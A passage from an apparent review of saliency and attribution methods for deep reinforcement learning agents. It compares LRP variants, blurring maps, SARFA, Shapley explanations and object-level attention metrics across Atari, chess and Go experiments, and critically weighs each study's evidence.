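In Ms. Pac-Man, the argmax map concentrated on the area around the player, while the z+-rule marked nearly every object in the maze. According to Huber and colleagues, the fine detail near the player shows that the agent will most likely move right next. This is their interpretation of one picture, and they did not check how often such predictions are correct.

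These three pairs of pictures are the evidence that the argmax rule is more selective. They show a clear difference, which is expected given the two argmax steps. But the paper gives no score for selectivity, such as the proportion of pixels above a certain value, and does not explain how the researchers chose the frames. We therefore don't know how large the effect is over a whole game or how much it varies between games. The researchers also did not test in the 2019 paper whether the highlighted pixels mattered to the network. In 2021, Huber and colleagues ran sanity checks on the argmax rule, used its maps in a user study and released the code.

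### Why not use a threshold?

The simplest alternative is to threshold the finished saliency map. One such filter kept only the 42 highest scores from the z+-rule, equal in number to about 0.6% of the pixels in an 84 × 84 image. It worked in Space Invaders but lost the player's position in Ms. Pac-Man.

Huber and colleagues argued from this that a cut-off that suits one game may show too much or too little in another, so each game needs its own, whereas the argmax rule has no number to set. They also argued that deleting values breaks conservation, meaning that the remaining scores no longer add up to the Q-value, which makes maps harder to compare.

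Multiplying the scores that survive a threshold by a constant makes them add up to the Q-value again, which answers the argument from conservation. It is also unclear whether conserving the total matters more than preserving the individual scores. A threshold leaves a surviving score of 5 unchanged, whereas the argmax rule raises it to 10 in the worked example.

The argument about tuning is stronger, but the test behind it was narrow. A fixed number of pixels is a crude cut-off because it ignores how the relevance is spread. The 2019 paper did not try keeping the highest scores until they make up half of the total, which would show few pixels in a simple frame and many in a crowded one. The argmax rule also has a limitation, since the sizes and strides of the network's filters fix how far it narrows a patch, and a viewer who finds the result too sparse or too crowded cannot adjust it.

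However, the argmax rule can preserve small objects that a threshold would remove. A threshold compares pixels across the whole frame, so it can remove a small object with modest scores if a large area elsewhere scores higher. The argmax rule compares only the inputs to one neuron at a time, so it keeps a modest contribution if it is the largest for that neuron. This may be why the player's position remained visible in Ms. Pac-Man, although the researchers did not investigate the cause.

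### Pruning a chosen share of the relevance

A later method, presented in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues, 2024), makes the amount of selection adjustable. It prunes the least relevant neurons in each layer before passing relevance further back. The user sets p, the share of the layer's total relevance that the method may prune. The method then redistributes the pruned neurons' relevance to the remaining ones, which conserves the total.

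Suppose three neurons in a layer have relevances of 5, 3 and 2, and p is 0.2. The method may remove up to 2 of the total of 10, so it drops the weakest neuron. It then multiplies the others by 10/8, which gives 6.25 and 3.75. With p at 0.5, the method also drops the neuron with a relevance of 3, and the strongest receives all 10, as under the argmax rule.

The two methods would treat the invented Space Invaders example in opposite ways. Pruning ranks a layer's neurons by total relevance, so the obstacle, with a total of 9, would disappear last. This avoids losing an object that comes second everywhere. But because pruning ranks the whole layer at once, as a threshold ranks the whole image, it may remove a small object with a low total early.

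Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues do not prune the pixels, because that would amount to applying a simple threshold. They tested the multiplication just described, called PLRP-λ, against a variant called PLRP-M, which sets the activations of the pruned neurons to zero and recalculates the division. They also offer an automatic setting for p that stops pruning once a further gain in sparsity would lose too much relevance, though the user still has to set that limit.

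Unlike the 2019 comparison, this study measured its results. The researchers applied both variants to two image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and raised p from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. One set of photographs came with outlines of the main object, and another consisted of 3,900 images from the ImageNet collection. They measured four things:

- Sparsity, using the Gini index, which is high when a few pixels hold most of the relevance. It rose sharply under both variants.
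- Localisation, the share of relevance that falls inside the outline of the main object. It rose steeply even when p was below 0.2, then began to fall at higher settings as the method pruned parts of the object too.
- Robustness, or how little the map changes after a small change in the image. PLRP-λ did better than ordinary LRP at every setting, and PLRP-M did worse at only a few. This test used just ten images.
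- Faithfulness, or how fast the classifier's output falls when the researchers alter the highest-ranked pixels first. It was slightly worse than for ordinary LRP in most settings. For the very highest-ranked pixels the output fell about as steeply as before, and the loss came mainly from the less important ones.

The robustness result shows that a sparse map can be stable, which is relevant to the concern about jumping patches. It does not show that the argmax rule is stable, since that rule gives all the relevance to one input, however small the margin. PLRP-λ also has a cut-off that a neuron can cross after a tiny change, but when p is low, only weakly relevant neurons are near it.

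The localisation score is higher when a map highlights the object that people care about, whether or not the network relied on that object. If a whale classifier partly used the splashes in the water, a faithful map of it would score badly. The faithfulness test is therefore the better guide here, and its results suggest that pruning makes the map much sparser but slightly less accurate about the weaker features.

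Pruning also differed from a threshold in tests on artificial genome sequences of 250 letters, where the researchers knew which patterns mattered. It kept some relevance inside those patterns even though it was weaker than the noise elsewhere. A threshold would have removed this weak signal before the stronger noise. The result supports the general argument for selecting inside the network, which Huber and colleagues had made from one example, but Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues did not test pruning on agents.

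Their review of earlier work mentions a different method with almost the same name as the 2019 method. In 2021, Jung and colleagues published "selective layer-wise relevance propagation", which passes relevance only through neurons with a positive gradient and does not follow the largest contributor. They designed it for maps that contrast one class with others, where subtracting two maps can erase a relevant object.

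### Relevance propagation on agents since 2024

Recent work on agents has combined LRP with other ways of reducing detail. In *Explainability of deep reinforcement learning algorithms in robotic domains*, Taghian, Miwa and colleagues (2024) combined it with graph networks, which represent an observation as entities and the relationships between them. LRP then assigns relevance to these entities and relationships instead of to pixels. They tested the combination in two environments built in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and used it to see which parts of the observation contributed to a decision, explain why some policies performed better than others, and reason about how an agent recovers from faults.

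In 2025, Beylier and colleagues applied LRP to agents trained with four different algorithms on Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. For most of the network they used a rule that is equivalent to the z+-rule when, as here, the inputs and activations are never negative. To save computing time and reduce noise, they selected neurons in the last hidden layer, which has 512. One pass of LRP gives each of these neurons a relevance, and the method keeps the smallest set that accounts for at least 90% of the total. A second pass then produces a separate map for each neuron in the set. The method adds up the resulting scores by object instead of showing them as heatmaps.

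This selection is milder than the argmax rule. It drops at most a tenth of the relevance in one layer, without redistributing the dropped part to other neurons. Each kept neuron can still spread its relevance over a wide area of the screen, so the selection alone does not produce a sparse picture.

The same researchers also trained agents to control a simulated human arm, whose observations and activations can be negative. For these agents, they used a rule that doubles the positive shares and gives negative contributions negative relevance. For the neuron with a relevance of 10 and contributions of 5, 3, 2 and −4, the messages become 10, 6, 4 and −10. The total is still 10, and the result now includes the input that lowered the output.

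Beylier and colleagues measured how four methods, including ordinary LRP, divided relevance between a game's objects and its background, which the 2019 paper did not measure. They used their own version of Pong, with 50 agents for each variant of the game. Two gradient methods and a perturbation method placed more than 60% of the relevance on the background, while LRP placed the largest share on the objects. LRP maps may thus be fairly concentrated even without selection, at least in a game with a plain background and few objects. The comparison did not include the argmax rule, so it does not show how much the rule would add.

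## Separating the reasons for an action from the value of the situation

The argmax rule and pruning make a map highlight less of the frame, but a map that starts from the whole Q-value may still mostly reflect the value of the situation. An action-specific map highlights what favours the chosen action over the others, rather than everything that changes the output.

A map can be selective without being action-specific. In Ms. Pac-Man, a map that marks only the score display leaves nearly the whole frame blank, but the score doesn't affect whether to turn left or right. A map can also be action-specific and still crowded, as when it marks four ghosts, a dozen dots and two corridors that all affect the turn.

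Work on action-specific maps for agents grew out of criticism of the blurring method that Greydanus and colleagues published in 2018.

### Blurring one spot at a time

The method starts with a blurred copy A of the current frame I and mixes the two, pixel by pixel, using a mask M that is close to 1 at the chosen point and fades to 0 around it:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M.

The mask has a standard deviation of five pixels, so the blur affects a small circle with soft edges. If the circle covers the ball in Pong, the network receives less precise information about where the ball is.

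The actor has one output per action. A function called the softmax turns these outputs into probabilities by raising e to the power of each and dividing by the total. The method compares the outputs before the softmax, because Greydanus and colleagues found that this gave sharper maps. If uₐ is the output for action a on the original frame and u′ₐ is the output on the blurred one, the score of the point is

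S = ½ Σₐ (uₐ − u′ₐ)², summed over all actions.

A second map scores the same point by its effect on the critic's estimate of the state value, ½ (V − V′)². The researchers drew the actor's map in blue and the critic's in red. They tested every fifth pixel in each direction, so an 80 × 80 pixel frame required 256 blurred versions per decision.

Their agents had a recurrent layer, and the method blurs only the current frame. An object can therefore stay dark on the saliency map even when the agent uses it, because the agent's memory already holds the object's position.

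### Strong agents and agents with a hidden hint

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But as the ball approached, the maps marked little except the agent's own paddle, and after the shot they marked only the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had instead learned a fixed series of moves that exploits a predictable opponent. The agent's memory could also partly explain why the maps barely marked the approaching ball, and the researchers did not change the opponent to see whether the shot still worked.

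The actor's map showed what the agent needed for its next move, while the critic's map showed what raised its forecast of future reward. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien first, and the critic's map highlighted the same alien as the agent fired, shortly before the reward. In Breakout, the actor's map came to highlight the ball and the paddle during training. The critic's map was nearly dark until the agent began to tunnel. Twenty frames later, it highlighted the far left of the wall and continued to do so for the next 70 frames.

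The maps also helped explain why some agents played badly. In Enduro, the actor's map marked the distant mountains instead of a nearby car, and in Frostbite it marked the goal at the top of the screen instead of the floe the agent had to reach. In Ms. Pac-Man, the ghosts were not marked, which led the researchers to inspect the rewards. They found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it.

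In a more controlled test, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to be right for the wrong reasons. They added a row of pixels at the top of each frame to encode a strong agent's most probable move. One set of agents learned to copy the strong agent's moves with these hints, while control agents were trained the same way with random values in the hint pixels. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two sets apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly in all three games tested, and the hint pixels were bright only for the agents that could use them.

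The researchers then showed videos of one agent of each kind playing Breakout to 31 students, first without maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Students' answer | Video alone | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18 after students saw the maps. When asked what the agent with hints mainly used to decide, 67.7% of students named the ball before seeing the maps, and the same percentage named the hint pixels afterwards. Every student saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could come from a second viewing, though their written comments mention the bright dots.

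### Changes that leave the choice alone

Hint pixels are an easy case for this method because they determine the action. In ordinary play, the method can highlight regions that don't explain the agent's choice, because it sums changes over all actions. A region that shifts every output equally, as the score display may do, is still highlighted. So is a region that greatly changes the output for one action the agent would never take. And because the method squares each change, the map doesn't show whether a region supports the chosen action or counts against it.

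Iyer and colleagues solved part of the problem in 2018 by measuring only the fall in the chosen action's Q-value, Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a), where s′ is the altered state. This ignores the hopeless action and shows whether the chosen action's value rose or fell, but a fall shared by all the actions still counts in full. Huber and colleagues made a similar change to the blurring method for their 2021 benchmark, and the method's maps then depended much more on what the output layer had learned.

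Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), a method that compares the chosen action with its alternatives. The work began when they tried to find out which chess pieces influenced the moves of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by reinforcement learning. They found that existing saliency maps missed important pieces or marked irrelevant ones (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2020, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)*).

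One of their examples shows the difficulty. White moves a bishop to the square b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. The move works because a white knight guards that square. Three removals from the board have different effects:

- Without the white knight, the bishop move loses its point, while other moves are much less affected.
- Without the white queen, White's position is worse whatever White plays, so the Q-values of all moves fall by a similar amount.
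- Without a certain black pawn, a different bishop move becomes more attractive, while the Q-value of the move to b6 stays the same.

The blurring method's formulas mark all three pieces, because removing any one of them changes some output. Puri and colleagues wanted a score that marks only the knight. They use "specificity" for the property that excludes the queen and "relevance" for the property that excludes the pawn.

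### How SARFA computes a score

SARFA needs only the agent's Q-values before and after a change to the input. In chess and Go the change removes a piece, and in Atari games it blurs a spot. The method then takes four steps.

First, it turns the Q-values into relative preferences with a softmax. For the chosen action â,

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

The drop in this value after the alteration is Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â). Adding the same amount to every Q-value leaves P unchanged, so a region that only makes the situation better or worse has a Δp of zero.

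Second, it leaves out the chosen action and applies a softmax to the rest. The result, P_rem, describes how the rejected actions compare with one another.

Third, it measures how far the alteration shifted that comparison, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σₐ P_rem(s′,a) × ln [P_rem(s′,a) / P_rem(s,a)], summed over the rejected actions.

D is zero if their relative preferences stay the same and grows as those preferences shift. The method converts D into a similarity K = 1/(1 + D), which is 1 when there is no shift and approaches 0 as the shift becomes very large.

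Fourth, it combines the two measures with a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of them is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

For implementing the method, the original paper is a better source for K than either version of the benchmark by Huber and colleagues. The 2021 version gives K as the divergence itself, which would raise a region's score for disturbing the rejected actions. The 2022 journal version gives the fraction but reverses the order of the states before and after the alteration, which generally changes the divergence.

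### A worked example

An agent in a maze can move left, right or up, with invented Q-values of 3, 2 and 1. It moves left, and P(s,left) is 0.67. The table shows the effect of hiding the score display, some dots on the left, or a ghost on the right. The blur score is half the sum of the squared changes in the three Q-values.

| Hidden region | New Q-values (left, right, up) | Blur score | Δp | K | SARFA score |
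|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score display | 1, 0, −1 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dots on the left | 1, 2, 1 | 2 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| Ghost on the right | 3, 4, 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The two methods rank the display and the dots in opposite order. The display's blur score is three times that of the dots, although hiding the display leaves the agent's choice unchanged and hiding the dots makes the agent turn right. SARFA gives the display a score of zero because it uses the harmonic mean of Δp and K, whereas an ordinary average would have given 0.5. This matches what Huber and colleagues noticed in real games, where none of the SARFA maps they looked at marked the score display.

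Like hiding the black pawn, hiding the ghost raises the value of a rejected action and leaves the chosen one unchanged. By the principle of relevance, the ghost should not appear in the map, but the formula scores it nearly as high as the dots. K barely changes because moving right already held 73% of the preference among the two rejected actions. Even if hiding the ghost raised the value of moving right without limit, K would not fall below 0.76, and the SARFA score would rise to 0.71. With only two actions available, K is always 1, so it cannot separate relevant features from irrelevant ones.

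In this case the formula may give a better explanation than the principle. Miller's review found that people explain an event by contrasting it with an alternative, so someone who asks why the agent went left instead of right wants to hear about the ghost. A strict relevance filter would remove the ghost, even though it is the main reason not to go right. Whether the ghost belongs in the map depends on whether the reader is asking what makes the move good or what makes it better than another move.

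The softmax adds another difficulty because its results depend on the scale of the rewards. In the Seaquest agent that Wang and colleagues measured, the two best actions differed in value by only 0.04 on average. If they were the only two actions, the softmax would give them preferences of 51% and 49%. A region responsible for the whole gap would have a Δp of about 0.01, even though it determined the choice of an agent that always takes the best action. Multiplying all the rewards by 100 would not change the best action but would raise that Δp to almost 0.5. Puri and colleagues include no setting to correct for scale.

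### Testing SARFA on chess

To compare SARFA with the two earlier scores, Puri and colleagues collected 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for each solution, and a majority vote decided which pieces counted. The researchers used the moves of the chess program Stockfish to test how well each method's scores separated these pieces from the rest.

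SARFA did better than both alternatives, with an area under the curve of 0.92, meaning that a piece the experts considered important had about a 92% chance of scoring higher than one they did not. The full formula also did better than Δp alone, K alone, or their ordinary average, geometric mean or minimum. When the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each position, the result stayed at 0.92.

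The experts judged which pieces mattered for the solution, not which ones affected Stockfish's calculation. The two sets probably overlap in puzzles with only one good move, but a map could match the experts' choices and still misrepresent the program. The researchers used a version of Stockfish that is not a trained neural network but searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions with hand-designed rules. SARFA can handle this version because the method needs only the program's outputs. The researchers also show one comparison on Leela, a chess agent trained by reinforcement learning.

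In a separate study, 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000 received 15 puzzles. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with a map from one of the three methods.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 seconds |
| Blurring method's score (all actions) | 40.84% | 70.95 seconds |
| Fall in the chosen action's Q-value | 24.60% | 102.26 seconds |

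Players did better with SARFA's maps than with no map, and worse with the other two kinds. According to Puri and colleagues, the maps that counted all actions confused people by marking several pieces unrelated to the solution. They describe the maps based on the chosen action's Q-value as marginally better than none, but their own results contradict this, since players with those maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players without a map. This is a warning about selective maps, because the Q-value maps marked only a few pieces, but the wrong ones, and hurt players more than the crowded maps did.

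The design limits what the study can show about understanding an agent. Every map explained the correct move, so a good map was in effect a hint about the solution. The players did not have to predict what the agent would do elsewhere or judge whether it played well. Puri and colleagues also report no significance tests, and 40 players attempting 15 puzzles each would make at most 600 attempts across the four conditions.

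### Examples from Atari and Go

For Breakout, Pong and Space Invaders, Puri and colleagues reused the agents and frames of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA's maps marked smaller areas, while the older maps also marked several regions that Puri and colleagues considered irrelevant to the action. These comparisons use single frames, and no one independently established which regions mattered. The agents were actor-critic agents, which output action probabilities instead of Q-values, and the paper does not explain what replaced the Q-values in SARFA's formula.

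The Go example uses MiniGo, an agent trained like AlphaGo. Four white stones threaten three black ones, and Black responds by starting to surround the white group. The all-actions score marked almost every stone on the board, while the score based on the drop in the move's Q-value marked only a few. SARFA marked the four white stones and the surrounding black stones that could help capture them.

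To test action-specificity more directly, the researchers made separate SARFA maps for the three best moves in one chess position. A pawn on g7 was bright in the map for the queen move that protects it and dark in the other two. A map of the state value would be identical for all three moves.

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing pieces one at a time has limits. SARFA cannot mark an empty square, though an open line is often the reason for a chess move. It also overlooks pieces that can replace each other. If two knights guard the same square, removing either one changes little, so SARFA may highlight neither even though the move depends on at least one of them being there. Some removals also produce positions that could not occur in the game, where the agent's Q-values may mean little.

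### A competition between outputs

Image classifiers have a related problem, since maps for different labels often mark the same pixels. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (Gupta and Arora, 2019) addresses this by making a map for every possible label and comparing the labels' scores at each pixel. A pixel with a positive score for the chosen label stays in the map only if no other label gives it a higher score, and a pixel with a negative score stays only if no other label gives it a lower one. All other pixels become blank.

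The main version of the competition method multiplies each pixel's brightness by its gradient, and another version applies the competition to layer-wise relevance propagation. The rule makes maps sparser and more specific to the output. In a network with random weights and 1,000 labels, a pixel would have only about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving, so the map should be almost blank, and experiments showed that it was.

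Gupta and Arora did not test their rule on agents. Applying it to Q-values would only partly remove the value of the situation, because the rule selects which pixels to keep but does not subtract what the outputs have in common. Suppose a pixel in the score display contributes 10.1 to the Q-value of the chosen action and 10 to that of each alternative. The pixel would keep its full score of 10.1, although only 0.1 of that distinguishes the chosen action from the others.

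### When the value is what the reader wants

A saliency map that leaves out the value of the situation omits information that some readers need. A developer may want to know why an agent predicts a high score just before it loses. A chess player may want to know why a program rates White as winning, rather than why it moved the bishop. In the example above, SARFA leaves the white queen dark because losing it would make every move worse, but the queen might be the most important piece for explaining why the program rates White as winning.

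*Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (Spinnato, 2025) explains the value of a position by dividing Stockfish's evaluation among the pieces. Spinnato contrasts this aim with SARFA's, which is to explain a move. He converts the evaluation into White's probability of winning, then estimates each piece's Shapley value, which is its average effect on that probability over all the orders in which one could add the pieces to a board with only the two kings. Two kings alone are a draw, which counts as 0.5, so the pieces' values add up to Stockfish's estimate for the full position minus 0.5.

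In one position, a white rook with open lines contributes 0.56 towards White, while a black rook hemmed in by pawns contributes only 0.32 towards Black. In another, a white pawn helps Black because it blocks a checkmate. Unlike removing one piece at a time, averaging over many boards partly accounts for pieces that depend on each other. But a piece's value is then not the change that removing it from the actual position would cause. Many of the averaged boards could never arise from the game being explained.

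*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023) argues that Shapley values applied to an agent's value function explain the function's predictions, not the agent's behaviour or performance. If the function predicts 50 points and the agent earns 5, a map of the state value would explain the prediction of 50. Shapley values applied to the policy explain the agent's decisions, but not how well it performs.

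*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates three things a person might want explained: behaviour (how the agent acts), outcome (the consequences of its actions) and prediction (the agent's estimate of those consequences). Greydanus and colleagues' actor map concerns behaviour, and their critic map concerns prediction. SARFA also concerns behaviour, though for a Q-value agent it infers the reasons for an action from the agent's predictions. None of these maps measures how much a feature contributes to the reward the agent later collects.

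Greydanus and colleagues showed one map for the action, in blue, and another for the value, in red. Separate maps preserve both kinds of information, but they double the number of maps per episode, which is already too high.

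## Measuring attention to objects, and networks that select regions themselves

Scoring each object instead of each pixel makes a saliency map far smaller. In Breakout, four numbers for the ball, the paddle, the bricks and the score display can replace the 28,224 pixel scores for a single decision, and researchers can average these object scores over many frames. Another way to make the map more selective is to build an attention layer into the agent so that the network selects regions itself.

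### Hiding one object at a time

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score objects by removing them from the image. They first find the objects by template matching, sliding a small picture of an object, such as a ghost, across the screen and recording every position where it matches closely. They then paint over one object in the background colour and run the network again. The object's score is the resulting fall in the chosen action's Q-value. The score is positive if the object raised the Q-value, as a nearby dot might in Ms. Pac-Man, and negative if the object lowered it, as a ghost might.

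Iyer and colleagues say their method needs 2k passes through the network for k objects, but k + 1 would be enough, with one pass for the original screen and one for each object. A screen with ten objects would then take 11 passes, compared with the 256 blurred frames per decision in the method of Greydanus and colleagues.

The need for templates limits the method more than the computation does. Someone has to supply a template for every kind of object, and a second one for a ghost that changes colour. Anything without a template counts as background and never appears in the map, even if the network relies on it heavily.

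The same researchers also gave the agent the results of template matching as extra input. They added one channel for each kind of object, with a 1 at every pixel the object covered and a 0 elsewhere. A companion paper, *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), presents both the channels and the maps, and Iyer and colleagues report that agents with the channels outscored those without them. Adding the channels requires training a new agent, but the maps can be made for an existing deep Q-network without them, by hiding an object and comparing Q-values.

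To test the maps, forty people first watched short clips of a Ms. Pac-Man agent and judged whether three object maps came from the clip they had just seen. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then predicted the agent's next move in ten new clips, with half the participants seeing maps and half seeing ordinary screenshots. The map group was right 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, but the difference was not significant.

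The averages hide large differences between clips. In one, the agent could turn left towards a cherry or continue down towards some dots. There, 75% of the people with screenshots expected it to go for the cherry, while 60% of those with maps correctly expected it to continue down. In another clip, the group with screenshots did better. The maps left out the walls and did not identify the objects, so each group had information that the other lacked.

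### Adding up relevance by object

In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score pixels without altering the image, then assign the scores to objects. They call the result attention, although their agents have no attention layer.

The agents played Pong. For each one, the researchers sampled 150 inputs in which every object was visible and none overlapped, and a program labelled the pixels of each object. As described earlier, the method keeps the neurons in the last hidden layer that hold 90% of the relevance and makes a separate map for each. The hierarchical-attention score of an object o is

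h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × R̄ₒᵏ(x).

Here X is the set of inputs, Rₖ(x) is the relevance of neuron k to the output, and R̄ₒᵏ(x) is the average relevance of the object's pixels in that neuron's map, ignoring pixels with a score of zero. An object scores highly if, in many frames, its pixels are relevant to the neurons that contribute most to the output.

A second metric covers combinations of objects. For a set of objects T,

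c(T) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × δₖ(x;T),

where δ is 1 if every object in T scores more than a quarter of the neuron's highest object score and every other object scores zero. Otherwise δ is 0. The metric therefore measures how much relevance belongs to neurons that draw on exactly those objects. In Pong, most of it belonged to neurons that drew on the balls alone or on the balls and one of the paddles. A neuron that draws on the ball and the agent's paddle might track the distance between them, though the metric cannot confirm this.

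In their 2025 study of attention trajectories, Beylier and colleagues changed the first formula. They add up the relevance of an object's pixels instead of averaging it:

h(o) = (1/|X|) Σₓ Σₖ Rₖ(x) × Σₚ Rₚᵏ(x), with p running over the pixels of o.

Ranking objects by their average relevance per pixel can reverse the order given by their summed relevance. Suppose the bricks cover 600 pixels with a relevance of 0.1 each and the ball covers 4 pixels with a relevance of 5 each. The bricks have the larger sum, 60 compared with 20, but the ball has the larger average. A sum measures how much of the total relevance an object accounts for, and it favours large objects. Comparing agents on the same frames largely removes this bias, because the bricks cover the same area for every agent.

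Throughout training, the researchers repeatedly compute the profile on the same 50 inputs, so any change in an object's score must come from changes in the network's weights. Plotting the scores over time gives one curve per object, and these few curves replace thousands of heatmaps.

### What the curves revealed

The 2024 study trained 50 agents on each of three versions of Pong. The first was the ordinary game. The second added a second ball that had no effect on the reward. In the third, returning the extra ball earned a point and missing it lost one. Agents trained on the second version were still using the extra ball at the end of training.

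To test whether this affected the agents' play, the researchers sent both balls towards the paddle at once, too far apart for the agent to reach both. They repeated this along 100 different paths. Agents mostly went for the ball with the higher attention score, though those whose game included a worthless ball still hit it sometimes. In the 2025 version of the test, swapping the balls' colours did not change the agents' preferences. Attention to the paddle appeared late in training, at about the time the score improved.

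In the 2025 study, the researchers trained ten agents per Atari game with each of four algorithms. These were the actor-critic methods A2C and PPO, along with DQN and QR-DQN, a DQN variant that predicts a range of possible returns instead of one average. In Breakout, all the agents first shifted attention from the bricks and score display to the ball and paddle, before their scores had noticeably risen, but their attention later diverged.

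| Algorithm | Attention on the bricks | Final score | Play after the bricks change colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C and PPO | About 20% | About 400 | About as good as before |
| QR-DQN | About 60% | About 400 | Near-total failure |
| DQN | About 60% | About 200 | Near-total failure |

Changing the colour of the score display and the wall, which altered a similar number of pixels, had no measurable effect on any of the agents. This is much better evidence than a heatmap and an explanation of it, because the profiles identified a feature that some agents relied on and a controlled experiment confirmed that those agents failed without it. QR-DQN matched the scores of A2C and PPO, so the score alone would not have revealed its weakness.

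The experiment does not establish why the algorithms differ. Beylier and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the replay buffer, the stored past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from. Another part may come from the kind of output LRP starts from. A DQN's outputs are forecasts of score, which depend on the bricks that remain, whereas action probabilities need not include that forecast. The starting point can't be the whole explanation, because changing the bricks' colour ruined the agents' play as well as their forecasts.

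Profiles also differed between algorithms in Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. The separation ranged from 0.80 in Pong to 0.93 in Ms. Pac-Man, on a scale from 0 (the groups overlap completely) to 1 (they separate completely). Two gradient methods and a perturbation method reproduced the main pattern, including the finding that DQN and QR-DQN rely heavily on the bricks.

The method also works for inputs other than images. A simulated arm had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a screen, using vision and proprioception (its joint angles and muscle forces). The agents relied more on proprioception than on vision, which suggested that they had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with buttons that moved by up to 10 centimetres attended significantly more to the buttons. But these agents scored −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the original agents, so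 the two groups also differed in skill.

Someone must still decide in advance what counts as an object, and Beylier and colleagues note that distances and speeds are hard to label. Excluding frames in which objects overlap also leaves out moments such as a ghost reaching the player, which may be the ones a developer most wants to understand. The curves describe what an agent relies on in general, but they cannot explain why it moved the paddle left at a particular moment.

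### Free-Lunch Saliency

The convolutional layers of an agent's network turn the image into a grid of features. An attention layer computes a weight for each position and multiplies the features there by that weight. The agent learns the weights through the same training that teaches it to play, so nobody has to label regions or supply templates. Using the weights as a saliency map takes hardly any extra computation.

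In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) placed an attention layer after the last convolution of the standard network. The SoftPlus function, ln(1 + eˣ), keeps the weight at each position positive. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and forcing them to do so lowered the score in most games. To draw the saliency map, the method colours the image patch behind each position, with brightness proportional to the position's weight.

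The version with the standard network, called Sparse, has patches of 36 × 36 pixels, so its maps are coarse. A second version, called Dense, has smaller patches and produces much sharper maps, but it has so many positions that the full network would not fit into a graphics card's memory. The researchers therefore added up the features over all positions before the next layer, a step called sum-pooling, which discards information about where things are.

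They trained five agents of each kind on six games with PPO and tested every agent in 8,192 runs.

| Game | Standard network | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 6,949 | 6,634 | 866 |
| Breakout | 618 | 624 | 532 |
| Enduro | 3,808 | 5,094 | 2,114 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4,874 | 5,421 | 4,977 |
| Seaquest | 1,920 | 2,440 | 1,368 |
| Space Invaders | 3,867 | 9,359 | 1,549 |

The Sparse version did not lower the score, which is the "free lunch" of the title. Its apparent gains are less certain, since the standard deviation in Space Invaders was 13,230, larger than the average. The Dense version scored lower than the standard network in five of the six games, but the sharper maps may not be the cause, because adding sum-pooling to the Sparse version lowered its score in every game, to 3,356 in BeamRider and 1,847 in Space Invaders.

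Some of the sharp maps are easy to interpret. In Seaquest, where the submarine must surface for air, the weights concentrated around the oxygen bar as it ran low, and the submarine then rose. The coarse maps helped reveal that another Seaquest agent ignored targets near the top of the screen.

### Comparison with human gaze

Nikulin and colleagues compared their maps with eye-tracking data from Atari-HEAD, a collection of 44 hours of human play. One of their measures, normalised scanpath saliency (NSS), rescales a map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked. A score above 0 means the map was brighter at those points, on average, than it was as a whole.

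Shuffled AUC is the probability that a saliency map is brighter at a point where people looked in this frame than at a point where they looked in another frame, so chance is 0.5. This corrects for habits such as looking at the centre of the screen. A map that always highlights the centre can score well on NSS but gets no advantage on shuffled AUC.

| Game | NSS, Sparse | NSS, Dense | Shuffled AUC, Sparse | Shuffled AUC, Dense |
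|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.51 | 1.39 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Enduro | 1.59 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.63 | −0.14 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Seaquest | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Space Invaders | 1.66 | −0.23 | 0.66 | 0.42 |

Nikulin and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested, including two earlier attention designs, did better than chance and that none was clearly best. Four of the scores in the table are below chance, so only the second conclusion holds. The Enduro results show why both measures are needed. The Sparse map has a high NSS of 1.59 but a shuffled AUC of only 0.53, so it covers the part of the screen where people usually look but barely follows where they look in a particular frame.

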